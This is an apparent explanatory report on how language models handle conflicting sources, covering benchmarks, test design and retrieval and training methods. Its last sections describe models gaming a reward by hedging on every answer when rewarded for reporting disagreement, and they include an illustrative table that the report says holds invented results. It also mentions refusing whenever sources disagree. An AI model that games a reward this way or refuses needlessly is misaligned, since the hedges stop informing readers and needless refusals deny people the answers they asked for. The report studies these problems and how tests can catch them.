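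A good answer can get very different scores depending on how the program splits it into claims and labels the pages. If the program treats "Bottle experiments give 878 seconds and beam experiments give 888" as one claim, every page supports part of it. Partial support counts as support, so both scores are zero. If the program splits the sentence in two and labels the beam page as contradicting the bottle figure, and the bottle pages as contradicting the beam figure, CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5. That is worse than the answer that hid the disagreement. Strictly, a page about beams doesn't contradict a statement about bottles, but the labelling model has to label it that way for the answer to score well.

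The labelling itself works fairly well. On 2,293 test claims, Gemini-3.5-Flash found 90 percent of the conflicts, and 98 percent of those it reported were genuine according to the test's labels. But those labels are not fully reliable. When the team checked 50 of the errors, 28 were faults in the test data. The test also counts as conflicts some differences that a careful reader would resolve, such as population figures for Cleveland, Wisconsin, from different dates.

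### Half the claims in conflict

Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. One prompt didn't mention conflict, one asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and one gave detailed rules for hedging, attributing claims and noting conflicts. The table gives CS-C.

| Model | Plain prompt | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
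|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Whatever the prompt, about half of the claims had at least one page supporting them and at least one contradicting them. CS-R was between 0.14 and 0.19, which implies that no more than about a third of the relevant pages disagreed with a typical disputed claim. The models mostly wrote what the majority of their sources supported.

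These results may understate what prompts can do. Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules led models to write sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y", which the study's measure can penalise. On the CONFLICTS benchmark, asking one model to classify the conflict before answering doubled its score for describing real disagreements.

The questions were also matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Criticism of infinite scrolling contradicts nearly every sentence in its favour, but a figure of 888 seconds contradicts only one number. In a report full of statistics, a much smaller share of claims could therefore be in conflict, but each conflict could do more harm.

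### A test for quantities

A test of disputed quantities needs a record for each question that lists every credible figure with its source, error, unit, date and definition. The record should also give the reason the figures differ, or "unknown" if nobody has found it. Each question should be one an ordinary person might ask, without the hints that Pan and colleagues left in some ElephantBench questions.

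The numerical questions dropped from SimpleQA Verified would be a good start for testing. Fane and Surdeanu's *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* also provides 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database. They tested four models and found that none reliably acknowledged the disputes. Reasoning hurt performance overall, although it helped larger models on ElephantBench, so testers should run each model with reasoning on and off.

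Figures should count as conflicting when their stated errors can't account for the difference, rather than when they differ by a fixed percentage. For example, two estimates of a city's population can be 5 percent apart and still agree within their errors.

The test also needs control items, where the sources don't really conflict. Their figures might differ only in rounding or units, or one might have replaced the other. Each answer gets separate marks for reporting each figure, naming its source, explaining the gap, and not inventing a disagreement.

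- Answer A: "A free neutron lasts 878.3 seconds on average, although estimates vary because of differences in methodology."
- Answer B: "About 878 seconds in bottle experiments and 888 in beam experiments that count protons. Nobody knows why they differ."

| Mark | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures reported | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Sources named | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Explanation matches the record | No | Yes |
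| No invented disagreement | Yes | Yes |

Answer A fails on the explanation because the record lists the cause as unknown. On a control item about Mount Everest, the same habit would produce "8,848.86 metres, although estimates vary", which fails the last mark, while "8,848.86 metres, including the snow" passes.

Reporting the four marks separately is better than adding them up, because a model could raise its total by listing more figures even if it invented causes. Each mark should also be something a grader can check against the record, such as whether the answer contains 888, which is much easier to grade than whether the answer is balanced. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, compared a panel of grading models with human reviewers, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.78 on whether the documents supported an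 answer's claims, but only 0.41 on whether the answer had handled the type of conflict suitably.

If the true value later became known, testers can also ask for a 90 percent interval and apply the interval score, which is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value. Lower scores are better. The June 1961 estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet missile launchers, treated as such an interval, scores 50 + 20 × 46 = 970 against the later count of four. An interval of 3 to 125, which covers the dissenting agencies' figures, scores 122. Testers could put questions about missiles and populations on one scale by dividing each score by that of a simple interval from the lowest source to the highest. A model may remember the Soviet count, so the best questions are those resolved after its training ended, such as population estimates that a new census has since tested.

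### Methods that leave the disagreement visible

A separate program can help a model handle disagreement by searching for conflicts between sources. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks documents twice. When someone uploads a file, a language model compares its passages with similar ones already stored, and a person decides whether to keep the old passage, the new one or both. When someone later asks a question, a second check compares the retrieved passages and adds a warning to the answer if they conflict.

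On passages from PDF files, the upload check found 79 percent of the conflicts, and 95 percent of its alarms were right. The conflicts it missed were typically between passages that were identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. An ordinary program that extracts and compares numbers with their units would be a useful addition for quantities. The second check instead raised false alarms on one test set, flagging 49 percent of the sentence pairs that neither agreed nor conflicted.

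A warning shows readers the conflict, but if someone keeps only one passage at upload, people who ask later won't know the conflict existed.

Wang and colleagues built a system that classifies each conflict between sources and handles it by type. It presents all sides of a difference of opinion, uses the newest of several dated figures and notes the change, and chooses the most credible source for a factual contradiction. Its accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than that of the best of six alternatives. Most of that gain came from finding and resolving conflicts, and the notes that make the conflicts visible added only about one point.

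Another approach, from Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, turns conflict into uncertainty. Each source divides its support between the possible answers and "don't know". Suppose one source gives 0.8 to 878 seconds and 0.2 to "don't know", and another gives 0.8 to 888 and 0.2 to "don't know". Multiplying the two gives

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for contradiction

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each lifetime

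0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "don't know"

The classical rule throws away the contradiction and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.44 for each lifetime and 0.11 for "don't know". Hossain and colleagues can instead move all of the contradiction to "don't know", which raises the value for "don't know" to 0.68. Their system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer, depending on the uncertainty. On a set of ambiguous questions, it handled 51 percent of conflicts properly, compared with 35 percent for an earlier method.

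Developers can also train the model itself. Mishra and colleagues taught four models to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering or refusing. The models improved most clearly at refusing when the documents couldn't support an answer. Untrained models scored at most 0.43 and trained ones at least 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and unnecessary refusals. Their handling of conflicts improved less. One model rose from 0.66 to 0.79 with detailed instructions, while another slipped from 0.81 to 0.78. The graders also agreed least with humans on these scores. The team warns against systems that refuse whenever sources disagree.

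In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), training rewards a model for listing several answers with a confidence for each. On medical cases, a measure of how many correct diagnoses the model listed rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the share of cases where its first choice was right fell from 55 to 43 percent. The model always lists a fixed number of answers, three in the medical cases, even if only one is plausible. An extra wrong answer doesn't lower the reward if the model gives it zero confidence, so the model doesn't learn when to stop. The confidences also describe the model's own uncertainty, which may have little to do with whether published sources differ.

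### Methods that choose a better single answer

Most other methods try to identify which side is right. Liu and colleagues showed four models the detected conflicts and asked them to answer the same multiple-choice questions again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On questions with a detected conflict, the models corrected 37 to 74 percent of their wrong answers and changed 2 to 4 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. In one case, a model switched to the wrong answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several authoritative-looking pages agreed on it. Because the format allowed only one choice, the gains show that the models got better at choosing an answer, but not that they became more open about disagreement.

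*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects conflicts between a document and the model's memory and gives the model the result as extra input. In the paper's tests, misleading documents overrode the model's correct knowledge much less often with this method. *ReCon* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models on both this type of conflict and conflicts between documents, with more practice on whichever type the model is learning less well. Neither method is designed to show the user both answers.

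*Don't Pick a Winner* explains why no fixed preference for documents or memory can work everywhere. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, always following the document scores 2f − 1 on average, where f is the share of documents that are right. That is 0.8 when 90 percent of documents are right and −0.5 when 25 percent are. If the model's memory is right 60 percent of the time, always relying on memory scores 0.2 in both settings. Following the document scores higher only when f is above 0.6, so a system needs a rough estimate of how reliable its documents are.

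A model can't tell which source is wrong from the size of the disagreement, because the size is the same either way. One existing method gives a document more weight the more the document changes the model's prediction. When a Llama model was given a misleading document on questions it could answer without one, it was wrong 70 percent of the time with this method, compared with 20 percent with ordinary prompting.

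The proposed system asks the model six times what it knows, and treats facts that it repeats as more reliable. The model then states what the document gives, what it remembers and how the two relate. If the task requires one answer, a small program estimates the probability P that each candidate is right and adjusts the document's candidate for π, the share of documents that the user expects to be right:

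new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share during training, 0.25. Suppose P is 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user sets π to 0.75, this multiplies the odds by 9 and raises P to 86 percent. The system gives an answer only if its probability is above one half, so it would now give the document's answer when before it would not.

One benchmark kept each question fixed and changed only the supplied facts. With a Qwen model, the system's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 45 percentage points, compared with 29 for the best alternative. With Llama, the margins were 35 and 27.5 points, and the method of Ye and colleagues scored 17, below ordinary prompting. The system's advantage depends on the model having useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, which Qwen mostly got wrong, the system scored 2 and ordinary prompting scored 11.

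A developer could show users the intermediate statement so that they see both answers, but the published scores cover only the final choice. The adjustment is also the same for all documents, so it can't be used to choose between an article on beams and one on bottles.

### When models hedge everything

Rewarding a model for mentioning disagreement may teach it to mention disagreement every time. Suppose training gives 1 point for reporting a real conflict and deducts c points for inventing one. If the model thinks a conflict exists with probability p, mentioning it earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

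p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a model earns one point for reporting a real conflict between sources, loses c points for reporting one that doesn't exist, and scores zero if it reports none. If c = 0, the model can maximize its score by saying "sources differ" in every answer. If c = 1, reporting a conflict raises its expected score only when the probability of a conflict is above one half. The mix of training questions also matters. If nine in ten involve a conflict, a model that always reports one still averages 0.8 points per question with c = 1.

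When a model hedges without being asked to, the hedge is only a weak sign that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent. If a model hedged every answer, readers would lose even that signal.

Testing on control items reveals the problem. The table shows invented results for a model before training and after each of two training schemes. The last column is calculated as if one in ten everyday questions involved a real disagreement.

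| | Reports a conflict on disputed items | Reports one on controls | Chance that a reported conflict is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 3% | 60% |
| Scheme A | 85% | 6% | 61% |
| Scheme B | 90% | 70% | 13% |

Scheme B scores best if only disputed items are counted. But its users would learn almost nothing from a reported conflict, because the chance of a real one would still be about 10 percent, as it was before they read the answer.

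Some evidence suggests that models don't drift towards false balance by themselves. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of the three models tested retreated from the consensus when users expressed scepticism about settled science, and Llama asserted it about three times as often. That experiment doesn't cover models whose developers reward them for mentioning disagreement.

Counting cautious words is an easy check. An auditing exercise in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses such counts to compare hedging on contested and settled topics, on the premise that a well-calibrated model should hedge on at least 67 percent of contested ones. But under a word count, Answer A would score for "estimates vary", while Answer B might score nothing because it simply states two figures.

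Controls also have to resemble the disputed items. If every disputed item is a physical measurement and every control asks for a capital city, a model can pass by hedging on all measurements. Testers can prevent this with matched pairs. For example, they can invent a particle, ask for its lifetime, and supply two laboratory reports that conflict in one version of the item and agree in the other. The question and the style of the documents stay the same, so the model has to compare the numbers.
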